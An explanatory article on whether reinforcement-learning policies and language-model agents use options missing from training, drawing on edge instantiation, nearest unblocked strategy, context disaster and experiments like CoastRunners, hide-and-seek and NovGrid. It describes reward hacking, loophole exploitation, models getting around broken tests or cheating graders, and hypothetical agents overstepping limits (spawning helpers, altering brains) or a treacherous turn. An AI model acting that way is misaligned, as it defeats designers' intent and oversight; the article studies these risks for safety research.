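# New options at test time: how reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents respond to affordances absent from training

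## Why does it matter whether an agent takes an option it was never trained on?

Artificial agents usually learn in one setting and work in another. A robot learns in a simulator and then moves through a real building, and a program that writes code practises on one set of tasks and then works on other people's computers. The second setting often contains something the first did not, such as an unlocked door, an extra tool or a gap in the rules. Whether a trained agent uses such an option is an old question in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for its actions. The question also matters in AI safety, where one of the older arguments predicts that a system that behaved well in training may behave badly once better-scoring options become available.

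Suppose an agent must get from one corner of a maze to a goal square by stepping north, south, east or west. The shortest open route takes 12 steps. A door on the east side of the agent's second square would cut the whole journey to 4 steps, but it stays locked throughout training. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and each step deducts 1, so the best possible score in training is 20 − 12 = 8. After training, somebody unlocks the door, which raises the best possible score to 20 − 4 = 16. The agent may go through the door, or it may walk past and take the 12-step route as before, scoring 8. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a similar maze, in which a shorter path opens after 3,000 steps while the longer one stays usable.

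### Reward, policy, exploration and frozen weights

The points in the maze are the reward, a number that the agent's surroundings return after each action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network. In the maze, the network takes a description of what the agent observes and outputs four probabilities, one for each direction, which add up to 1. On the square beside the door, a well-trained policy might give 0.97 to north and 0.01 to each of the others.

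Training adjusts the network's many parameters, called weights, so that actions that led to high total reward become more probable in similar situations. This only works if the agent sometimes tries actions other than the one it currently rates best, which is called exploration. A common method is to pick a direction at random in, say, one step out of twenty. In the maze, though, each push against the locked door loses the agent a point and gains it nothing, so training makes the push rarer.

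Developers normally stop changing a network's weights when training ends. Someone may still record the score, but it no longer alters the network. Suppose the trained policy has a 1% chance of stepping east through the unlocked door, and on one run it does so and reaches the goal in 4 steps. If the network receives only the current view of the maze as input, the probability of stepping east on the next run is still 1%.

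*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that the resulting network need not value reward at all. TurnTrout later limited the claim to model-free methods, which learn what to do without learning to predict the results of their actions. Seth Herd, in a reply on the forum page *When is reward ever the optimization target*, expects the claim to fail for exactly the powerful reinforcement-learning systems that people should worry about. The disagreement applies to the maze because an agent has reason to prefer sixteen points to eight only if it estimates both numbers in some form.

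### Edge instantiation

The safety argument starts from the claim that the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme case that the designer did not intend. The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this tendency in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article he last edited in March 2016. The designer has an outcome in mind and writes down a score that seems to favour it. Many ordinary-looking solutions score well, but the highest-scoring one tends to lie at an edge of the space of solutions, where it is a strange instance of the intended outcome or not an instance at all.

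It matters partly because a score usually leaves things out. Stuart Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. Yudkowsky's example is an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. If each face uses an amount of matter m, a stock M makes M/m faces, so a score based only on the number of faces is highest when m is as small as physics allows. Maximisation therefore leads systematically to tiny faces, whereas vagueness in the word "smile" alone would have produced a random misreading, perhaps a harmless one.

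His longer example is the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water, and the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the agent's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The designer then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays within that limit but builds other agents, which build more agents, and these flood the workplace.

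So the designer caps the score at 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and gives 0 otherwise. The agent still has a reason to do more, because it is never quite certain of success. A helper might break down, or something might take water out again. If simply filling the cauldron works with probability 0.999, and having a crowd of helpers refill it over and over raises this to 0.9999, then using the crowd has the higher expected score.

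An agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 may have the same problem. Four buckets and a flood both meet that standard, so the choice depends on the process that proposes the plans. Yudkowsky argues that a single maximising stage anywhere in the agent is enough to cause the problem. He imagines a plan-proposing routine that minimises its own disk use and happens to generate the flood first.

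Yudkowsky lists the argument's premises. One is that human values are too complicated for anyone to write out in full. The argument needs this premise because a score that captured those values completely would be highest for the outcomes people want. Another is that not every capable maximiser ends up favouring what people meant. He takes this from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

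*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's remark is likely true when a system drives some variable to unusual values, but doubts that it holds when the variables need only take plausible ones. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects more broadly that extreme settings are best only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no agent does. This objection has some merit, because an untried extreme plan may have side effects that lower the score. But uncertainty can also favour an extreme plan. In the capped cauldron example, the helpers are only worth building because ordinary filling might fail. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on whether the agent is unsure about the extreme plan or about the ordinary way of doing the job.

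### The nearest unblocked strategy

The 50-kilogram rule's failure is an example of the problem described in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a former wiki with many articles on AI alignment. According to the article, when a system ranks some option X highest and then receives a penalty meant to cover everything like X, it will often turn to the most similar option that the penalty misses.

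The article illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the system organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and set a 100-point penalty for doing so. The system turns to cocaine, so they add penalties for the drugs on the prohibited list, and it starts to consider researching a drug that is not on the list. The programmers then add patches to stop it from using separate machines to administer the heroin, paying humans to do it, or running advertising campaigns for voluntary use. The system goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds that it could alter human brains so that they produce the opiates themselves.

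In round i, the system has a utility function Uᵢ, and the humans dislike its best attainable option, Xᵢ. They add a penalty Pᵢ, so the new function is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ, and its best option looks acceptable. Then the set of options grows, and the new best option, Xᵢ₊₁, closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid Pᵢ.

Arbital's article predicts this only under three conditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever satisfies a criterion, so that it keeps searching when one result is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designer to check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can do that for chemistry. Third, the designer must be unable to specify exactly what counts as a good result. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition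 of winning, so its designers do not face an endless series of patches.

Suppose the door in the maze opens onto a bed of seedlings, which the score ignores. The designer finds footprints there and sets a penalty of 100 points for using the door. If a window beside the door gives a route of 5 steps, an agent that compares routes will climb through the window, because it scores 20 − 5 = 15 that way and only 8 on the old 12-step route. An agent that repeats the old route would never have touched the seedlings, with or without the penalty.

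In a comment on the article, Paul objected that sensible people would not build systems of this type. He thought "Maximise X, but rule out some bad solutions" was a doomed design, and suggested that AI researchers who are unconcerned by the problem may doubt that sophisticated systems will pursue explicitly represented goals. According to the reply, the disagreement was about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Experiments can provide evidence on this, because it is partly a question about how trained systems work.

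### More options, more problems

Yudkowsky's article gives a reason why the trouble described by both ideas may not show up early. An agent that gains new strategic options, or becomes able to search more widely, may go from solutions that all look normal to solutions that look extreme. He calls this the context change problem. For example, a weak system that is supposed to produce smiles can get them only by pleasing people, so it does that, and its developers conclude that it works as intended.

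Arbital's *Context disaster* puts the point semi-formally. Let U be the score that the system maximises, and V the real worth of the outcome to its designers, with V = 0 if they never switch it on. At first the system can think of and carry out only a small set of plans, Π₁; later it has a larger set, Π₂. Let π₁ be the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected U. Trouble from added options is the case where

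E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0.

Suppose the seedlings are worth 30 points to the designer, and the scoring rule and the agent's way of choosing are the same whether the door is locked or open. With the door locked, the highest-scoring plan has U = 8 and V = 8. With the door open, the highest-scoring plan has U = 16 and V = 16 − 30 = −14.

The agent and its designers both correctly expect a good result from π₁, so the agent is not deceiving anyone. Arbital separates this case from the "treacherous turn", in which a system already expects its long-run plans to go against its designers' wishes and behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

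A system can gain new options by becoming more intelligent and thinking of more, or because its environment changes to allow more while its intelligence stays the same. Arbital treats growing intelligence as the typical route and new material means as another. An experimenter can quickly create options of the second kind, for example by unlocking a door.

Arbital's formula assumes that the system behaves coherently enough to be treated as pursuing one utility function, so that it chooses from Π₂ as soon as Π₂ is available. This is true of a maximiser by definition, but it may be false of a neural network that learned to turn north on the second square. If it is false, the route through the door is still in Π₂, but no part of the network ever calculates how that route would score.

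### What an open door can reveal

While the door is locked, an agent that compares all its routes behaves the same as one that follows a learned habit. Both take 12 steps and score 8, so even a thousand more runs would not distinguish them. This is a problem for what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, the idea that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should establish that an AI is safe before its release. Arbital's reply is a statistical analogy in which draws from one barrel guarantee nothing about draws from another. Unlocking the door is like drawing from the second barrel, because it tests the agents in a new situation. Only the agent that compares routes should then switch to the 4-step route.

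*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes to define agency by this kind of switching. A system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two figures swap. A mouse that is aware of the change starts choosing left, which makes it an agent under this definition. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not respond if the pipe were wider.

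By this standard, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, since training in an altered maze would produce a different policy. They generally do not count the learned policy, because it is frozen. They exclude a thermostat for the same reason. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would operate as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

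The mouse has to be aware of the change, and an agent likewise needs some sign that the door is open. Without one, it has no reason to switch routes, however carefully it compares them. One of the planning agents in Sutton and Barto's maze never took the new path because the model it planned with still had a barrier there.

Trying a door that might be open is not always sensible either. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the door is unlocked and leads to the goal. Pushing a locked door wastes one step, so trying it yields 16 with probability p and 7 otherwise, while the old route yields a sure 8. Trying is better when 16p + 7(1 − p) > 8, that is, when p is above 1/9. If the agent faces 100 runs and can remember what it found, p need only exceed 1/801, because the agent risks one point once and may gain eight on every run. Ignoring a door that is visibly open may therefore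 be a reasonable guess on a single run, but it probably isn't over a hundred.

An agent can also take the new route without comparing it with the old one. A policy trained in many mazes may have learned to walk through any gap it sees, and would take the 4-step route out of habit. Going through the door is also far from edge instantiation, because a shorter path to the intended goal is a better solution that most designers would welcome. The worry applies only when an agent compares options and the highest-scoring option is one that nobody wanted, and only the seedlings example meets the second condition.

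### Affordances, and three ways for one to be new

The word "option" covers several different things, and experiments on trained agents have varied all of them. "Affordance" is a more exact word. The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". They depend on both the animal and the environment. A surface at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child, and a hand that can grasp a five-inch cube cannot grasp a ten-inch one. Gibson writes that a wall does not afford walking unless there is a door, a gate or a bridge. He also held that affordances are in a sense objective, and that an environment may contain many that no animal has yet taken advantage of.

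For an artificial agent, an affordance is something the environment lets it do with the actions it has. A loophole is an affordance that raises the measured score without doing what the designer intended. A novel affordance is one that was missing, useless or never tried in a given agent's training. It can be new in three ways, which look different for a maze-runner and for a language-model agent, a language model that repeatedly writes commands or tool calls and reads the results.

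| What is new | In the maze | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself | A fifth move, "jump", joins the four directions | A tool appears that did not exist during training |
| The effect of an old action | Stepping east used to hit a locked door and now leads through it | A command that used to fail for lack of permission now works |
| Only the use of it | The door was never locked, but no training run got any reward by pushing it | A command would always have worked, but no training run got any reward by using it |

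A new action is the hardest case for the maze policy because a network with four outputs can't produce a fifth move until someone adds an output and trains it. The language model can handle a new tool more easily, because it calls the tool by writing its name in the same characters it uses for everything else, and the text it reads can include a description of the tool. So a new action for one agent can be a new combination of old actions for another.

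When an old action has a new effect, the agent can perform the action, but its training discourages it from doing so. The maze policy lost a point each time it pushed at the door, and its weights reflect those losses. Kenton and colleagues have the same kind of change in mind when they define an agent.

Training has a different effect on an action that was always available but never earned reward. If no run tried it, training provided no evidence for or against it, and its probability depends on how the network generalises from other situations. If some runs tried it and earned nothing, training has probably made it rarer. This kind of novel option is the easiest to overlook in safety testing, because it requires no change to the environment and the designer may not know that it exists.

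### Frozen weights on both sides

Developers normally freeze the weights of both reinforcement-learning agents and language models before putting them to use. People often say that a reinforcement-learning agent is frozen after training while a language model keeps learning, but this is wrong about the weights. If a language model finds the door open on its first run and goes through it on its second, its parameters are the same in both runs.

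The maze policy and a language-model agent differ in their input. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of action a given h, which is everything the network receives. For the maze policy, h is the present view of the maze. For a language-model agent, h may include its instructions, a note that someone has unlocked the east door, and a record of each action it has taken and the result. The function π is fixed in both cases. But because the agent's input can include the results of earlier actions, its behaviour can change from one run to the next without any change in the weights, provided the record carries over.

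A fixed-policy agent has frozen weights, and its response to a situation hardly changes with what it has just experienced. An in-context agent also has frozen weights, but its behaviour changes with the instructions, observations and results in its current input or memory. To measure the difference in the maze, one could lead each agent through the open door once, return it to the start, and compare its probability of stepping east before and after. An agent whose probability stays at 1% has a fixed policy in this respect, while one whose probability rises from 1% to 90% is using its context.

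Both labels are matters of degree, and neither follows from the training method. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) places the memoryless policy, which maps the current observation straight to an action, at the simplest level of action generation, with the thermostat as its example. It also says that some advanced robotic grippers adapt their policy when part of the gripper becomes less responsive to control signals. These grippers do not work by reading text. A language model, however, can have habits so strong that a note about the door makes little difference to its behavior. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to classify as agents partly because one can tell them in ordinary language that the consequences of their actions have changed. Their discussion of frozen policies concerns reinforcement learning, but the remark suggests testing a language-model agent by telling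 it about the door and seeing what it does.

The phrase "never trained on" is also harder to apply to language models, because they go through more than one kind of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In RL post-training, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding answers that a program can check. Much of the systems' capability now comes from this second stage. Tillman (2026) attributes a recent speed-up in AI progress largely to models that spend more computation on each problem, chiefly through long chains of written reasoning trained with reinforcement learning. So a current language-model agent is usually also a reinforcement-learning policy, and comparing "RL agents" with "language models" can mean comparing two products of reinforcement learning.

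An option may be absent from pretraining, RL post-training, or both. A model's pretraining data may contain hundreds of descriptions of a well-known way to cheat an automatic grader, even if the model never earned reward for using it. The trick is then new relative to RL post-training but not to pretraining, and a model that uses it may be recalling those descriptions. Another model may have earned reward in RL post-training for getting around broken tests in a software environment that no public text describes. If it later gets around a different test, it may be repeating a rewarded habit, as a maze policy would if it had learned to walk through gaps. Options absent from both stages are harder to find. A tool whose rules were invented after training would qualify, although the model would still have learned about tools in general from pretraining, whereas the maze policy's only experience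 is of four directions and a locked door.

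## Why does a trained reinforcement-learning policy usually pass by options it was never rewarded for?

The maze policy's behavior comes from the rule that adjusted its weights during training. In policy-gradient methods, one of the main families in deep reinforcement learning, the update rule uses an action's reward only when the agent takes that action. The probability of an untaken action can still change for other reasons, but none of them depends on the reward it would have received.

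### How an action gains probability

For each available action a, the network computes a number θ(a), called a preference. The softmax formula turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

An action with a higher preference gets a higher probability, and no action's probability ever reaches exactly zero. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write out the learning rule for the simplest case, an agent that faces the same single choice over and over. The agent draws an action from π, receives a reward R and changes its preferences. A common variant, which Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) use in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, first subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the average reward:

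- the preference of the action taken changes by +η (1 − π(a)) (R − b);
- the preference of every other action changes by −η π(a) (R − b).

Here η is the step size, a small number that controls how much one result can change the preferences. The action taken becomes more probable if it did better than the baseline and less probable if it did worse.

At the start of training, the four directions at the square beside the locked door each have a preference of 0 and a probability of 0.25. The agent goes north and finishes the run with 8 points, 4 more than its average so far. With η = 0.1, the preference for north rises by 0.1 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.3, and each of the others falls by 0.1 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.1. The probability of north rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and that of east falls to 0.22.

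East became less likely although the agent did not try it. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so when north's probability rises, the other three must fall by the same total amount. The drop had nothing to do with the door, since south and west fell as much as east did.

An untried action's probability can also change because a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so an update made in one part of the maze changes the preferences in other parts. If the training maze had other openings on the east side of a square, and going through them was rewarded, the network might favour east here too. A policy can generalise this way to an option it has never tried, but it can just as easily generalise wrongly, because the network may treat a window like a door.

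Averaging the update over the agent's own choices shows how little the quality of a rare action counts. The expected change in θ(a) is

η π(a) (r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the action's average reward and r̄ is the average reward of the policy as a whole. The action's advantage is multiplied by its probability. An action that is 8 points better than average gets an expected push of 2η if the agent takes it a quarter of the time, but only 0.08η if the agent takes it one time in a hundred. TurnTrout's remark that reward strengthens the computations that came before it describes the same mechanism, since a reward that never arrives can't strengthen anything.

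Garg and colleagues call a policy saturated when it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. They gave an agent three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and started it with preferences of 10, 0 and 0, so the best action had a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An agent that stays at this probability has about a 4% chance of trying the best action at least once in 1,000 steps. In their experiment, averaged over 150 runs, agents using the ordinary update learned nothing from this starting point but learned well when they started with equal preferences.

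### Four unlikely steps

If the door is moved to the agent's starting square, the 4-step route has no step in common with the old one. A frozen policy that takes each of the four new steps with probability 0.01 completes the route with probability 0.01⁴, or about once in 100 million attempts. At one attempt per second, that would take roughly three years.

The number of unlikely steps matters much more than the length of the route. In the original maze, only the step through the door was unlikely, with a probability of 0.01. If the policy takes each of the other three steps with probability 0.97, it completes the route about once in 110 attempts. The actual chance depends on what the network does on the squares behind the door, which it never visited in training. If it is equally likely to move in any of the four directions there, the chance is 0.01 × 0.25³, or one in 6,400. It might also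 strongly favor the wrong direction and walk back out.

All these figures assume that the agent samples its actions from π. Developers often have a finished policy take its most probable action every time. In that case, the agent never goes through the door unless seeing it open changes which action is most probable.

### If learning continues

Continuing to update the weights helps when only one step is unlikely. If the agent goes east once, scores 16 against a baseline of 8, and updates with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the probability of going east rises from 0.01 to about 0.045. A few more successes would make east the usual choice.

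If an option requires four unlikely steps, the agent must complete all four by chance before it can learn from the result. Even with deliberate random exploration, the wait can still be long. Suppose an agent follows its habit but picks one of four directions at random on one step in twenty. It takes any particular unusual step with probability 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so it completes a particular sequence of four such steps about once in 41 million attempts.

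Nothing prompts the agent to explore more, either. The old route still scores 8 and the baseline is still about 8, so the difference R − b stays near zero. Blocking the old route would have lowered the agent's score, which would at least have signalled that something had changed. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of grid mazes whose rules change partway through training, and describes the same problem with a locked door that becomes unlocked. An agent that does not explore after the change may keep fetching a key it no longer needs.

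Even a drop in reward may not make a trained policy try other actions. Garg and colleagues trained agents on MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and swapped the effects of the left and right actions after 100,000 steps. The ordinary agent with the settings that had worked best before the swap never recovered. An agent using their alternative update, which changes only the preference of the action taken, did. Garg and colleagues attribute its recovery to its baseline, a learned estimate of the return, which was about −200. When actual returns came in far lower, the updates pushed the policy towards a more even spread of actions. The ordinary agent's policy showed no such jump. Opening a shortcut would not trigger this recovery, because it would not lower the agent's returns.

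Mei and colleagues, however, prove that when an agent faces one repeated choice and never stops learning, the ordinary softmax update keeps every action's probability from falling faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often and eventually settles on the best one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that some other algorithms lack this property. It measures how quickly an algorithm commits to an action that it happens to keep drawing. Some commit so fast that, after drawing one poor action enough times in a row, they may never try the others again. The softmax update commits just slowly enough to avoid this.

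"Eventually" can be a very long time. If an action's probability at update t is c/t for a constant c, the agent tries it only about 4.6c times between the millionth update and the hundred-millionth. The proof also covers only a single choice with fixed average rewards, not a route that gives a reward only after four unusual choices in a row. Nor does it apply to a policy whose weights are frozen.

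### Agents that estimate values

Value-based agents, by contrast, estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation and usually take the action with the highest estimate. These estimates also come from training, so the agent can miss a better option even though it compares options.

In the original maze, when the agent is on its second square, going north is worth 20 − 11 = 9 points because the goal is 11 steps away. Pushing the locked door to the east loses the agent a point and leaves it where it was, so going east is worth −1 + 9 = 8. If the agent stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each square and direction, training will bring these two entries close to 9 and 8. Unlocking the door raises the true value of going east to 20 − 3 = 17, but the frozen agent still goes north because its table still contains 8 for east.

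A neural network estimates the value of an untried action by extrapolating from similar cases, and the estimate may be far off in either direction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values a network assigns to combinations of situation and action missing from its data. These errors don't cancel out, because the agent takes the highest estimate. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5 points and a familiar one is worth 9. If the network's error on each untried action is independently +6 or −6 with equal chance, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them gets an estimate of 11. The agent then chooses that action over the familiar one, even though it is worth 4 points less.

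Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates values and a second learns to choose actions that the first rates highly. The learning agents could not act and learned only from records of another agent's experience. One record covered a whole training run of a million steps, with a lot of random noise added for variety. Another held a million steps from an already trained agent. In a third set-up, two agents learned at the same time from the same growing record, but only one of them acted.

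In all three cases, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. Even when it learned from a trained agent's record, which contained only good examples, it soon chose actions that the trained agent would not have taken, because its network overrated them.

An agent that acts while it learns can correct such mistakes by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error may even be useful in this setting as a form of exploration. Once the weights are frozen, poor results no longer lower the estimate, so the agent will repeat an overrated action every time it meets the same situation.

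A frozen value-based agent may walk through a newly opened door, but this alone is weak evidence that it has recognised a better route. An experimenter could test this by also offering a new opening that leads nowhere. If the agent walks through that one just as readily, its success with the door was probably luck.

### A move without an output

The fifth move, "jump", is a separate case because the maze network has no output for it. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) note in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods assume a fixed set of actions and need extensive retraining when the set changes. Their own network can accept new actions because it takes a representation of each one as input.

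If someone added a fifth output for "jump" without training it, how often the agent jumped would depend on the output's starting value, which is unrelated to whether jumping is a good idea. The probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 correspond to preferences of about 4.6, 0, 0 and 0. If "jump" starts with a preference of 0, the agent jumps about 1% of the time. If it starts at 5, the agent jumps about 60% of the time.

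The same accident can be more extreme in a value-based agent. In the maze, where north is worth 9, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value would never choose a new action with an untrained estimate of 0. In a task like MountainCar, where the expected return is around −200, the same kind of agent would choose the new action every time, because 0 is higher than its estimates for the other actions.

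### Loopholes that training did reach

None of this makes reinforcement-learning agents well behaved. They often exploit loopholes, provided that they come across them while they are still learning.

A well-known case is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

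DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat as an example of reward shaping, which gives an agent points for progress toward a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that each position has a fixed score and the agent receives the difference when it moves. With potential-based shaping, a boat that returned to its starting position would gain nothing overall. But the targets in the lagoon gave points on every lap, so going in circles was the better policy under the reward the agent received.

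The targets probably also made the loophole easy to find. A boat that steers almost at random will occasionally hit one, and each hit gives an immediate reward, so the update can strengthen the steering that led to it. The agent could therefore learn the circle one piece at a time. The four-step route in the maze gives a reward only at the end, so an agent that takes two of the steps and turns back receives nothing.

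OpenAI's later hide-and-seek experiment shows how much the search can find when training is long enough. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area, but they received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

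After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and within another 10 million the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But at 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp to get onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

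Riding a box had been possible since the first game, so it was novel only in that no earlier run had earned anything from it. The seekers began using it regularly roughly 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock away the ramps. In 380 million games, an event with a one in 100 million chance per game would occur about four times on average. The comparison is loose, because the policies kept changing and the seekers already knew how to handle ramps and boxes, which must have made the discovery much more likely. But it helps explain why very large training runs reach options that small ones miss. In the same experiments, runs that processed a quarter or less of the default amount of data per update never reached the stage where hiders lock the ramps away.

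In its account of the project, OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit the environment or its physics engine, and that it had not known some of the strategies were possible. Competition, which the maze lacks, helped the agents find them, because whenever one team improved, the other team's score fell and its old behaviour stopped being good enough.

Smaller tests gave similar results. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested a policy-gradient agent, A2C, and a value-based agent, Rainbow, in several simple mazes where the observed reward, the score given to the agent, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. With some tuning, both agents became good at collecting the observed reward but did poorly on the hidden one. This was expected, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with the difference.

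If the door had been open from the start of training, the maze policy would have learned to go through it. Each direction initially has a probability of 0.25, so the policy would take the four steps of the short route by chance about once in 256 attempts, compared with once in 100 million after training behind a locked door. The first success would score far above the average, and later updates would make the policy take the route regularly. If the designer's seedlings grew on the other side, the policy would learn to trample them, because the score does not include damage to them.

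## What did reinforcement-learning agents do when a shortcut was opened after training?

In the most direct of the experiments that come close to testing this, a pool of lava that used to end the run became safe to walk on, which shortened the route to the goal from about 18 steps to about 6. Two agents eventually started crossing it. A third had still not done so after 2.5 million further steps, even though its weights could still change. Most deployed agents have frozen weights, so these agents had more opportunity to adapt than they would usually have in deployment.

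### A grid world that changes its rules

The lava experiment uses NovGrid, the software mentioned earlier in the example of a door that becomes unlocked. NovGrid is built on MiniGrid, a widely used collection of small grid mazes. The experimenter picks an episode (one run from start to finish), and from then on the software builds the maze according to different rules. The agent gets no warning, and its goal, available actions and observation format stay the same.

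Balloch and colleagues sort the possible changes by what happens to the best solution:

- A barrier makes it longer. A door that needed one key now needs two.
- A delta changes the steps but leaves the length about the same. A different key now opens the door.
- A shortcut makes it shorter. The door no longer needs a key.

NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made changes. Besides the unlocked door and the safe lava, the shortcuts include letting the agent pick up objects from two squares away instead of one and moving it two squares with each forward step. The faster movement may also cause a policy that learned to move one square at a time to overshoot.

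Barriers and deltas usually lower the score of an agent that carries on as before. Balloch and colleagues show this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. They trained an agent for 500,000 steps in a maze with two keys and one door, then switched which key opened the door. The agent's score fell to about 0.05, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a perfect one nearly 1. It took about 300,000 more steps to level off again, at 0.8.

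Opening a shortcut need not lower an agent's score, so the change is hard for agents to notice and its effect is hard for experimenters to measure. An agent that never finds the shortcut gets the same score as one whose maze never changed.

### The lava that became safe

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared three agents in an 8 × 8 maze with lava along the side nearest the goal. During training, stepping on the lava ended the run. After 50,000 episodes, when all the agents had settled on a route, the lava became harmless. It looked the same, so an agent could discover this only by stepping on it.

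An agent that reaches the goal after t steps scores 1 − t/640, and one that never reaches it scores 0. A score of 0.972 corresponds to about 18 steps, and 0.991 to about 6. The route across the lava is a third as long as the old one, but taking it raises the score by only 0.019.

The three agents were PPO, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, which the study introduces. DreamerV2 and WorldCloner each have a world model, which predicts what the agent's actions will do. DreamerV2 learns its world model as a neural network. WorldCloner combines a PPO policy with a world model made of explicit rules, each consisting of a set of conditions, an action and the resulting change. For example, a rule might be that moving forward from certain squares advances the agent by one square. A single observation that contradicts a rule is enough to split or replace it, whereas a neural network may need many examples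 to adjust.

The three agents also faced two other changes. In one, a different key opened a door, and in the other, safe lava became deadly. The table gives average scores over three runs, before and after each change.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly lava becomes safe (shortcut) | 0.972 → 0.991 | 0.965 → never found the shortcut | 0.972 → 0.991 |
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 0.973 → 0.971 | 0.971 → 0.973 | 0.972 → 0.970 |
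| Safe lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 0.992 → 0.971 | 0.992 → 0.968 | 0.992 → 0.972 |

When the lava was safe from the beginning (last row), DreamerV2 scored 0.992, which takes about 5 steps, so it had learned to cross. It missed the lava route only when it had first trained in a maze where lava was deadly (first row).

PPO and WorldCloner eventually found the route across the lava, but they took more than 25,000 steps to show any reaction. At 18 steps a run, that is about 1,400 runs along the old route after the lava had become safe. Balloch and colleagues attribute the eventual discovery to small variations in the two agents' behaviour. This fits the softmax rule, which never gives an action a probability of zero. Neither agent had ever chosen an action while standing on lava, so what it did after first stepping there depended on how its network generalised from other squares.

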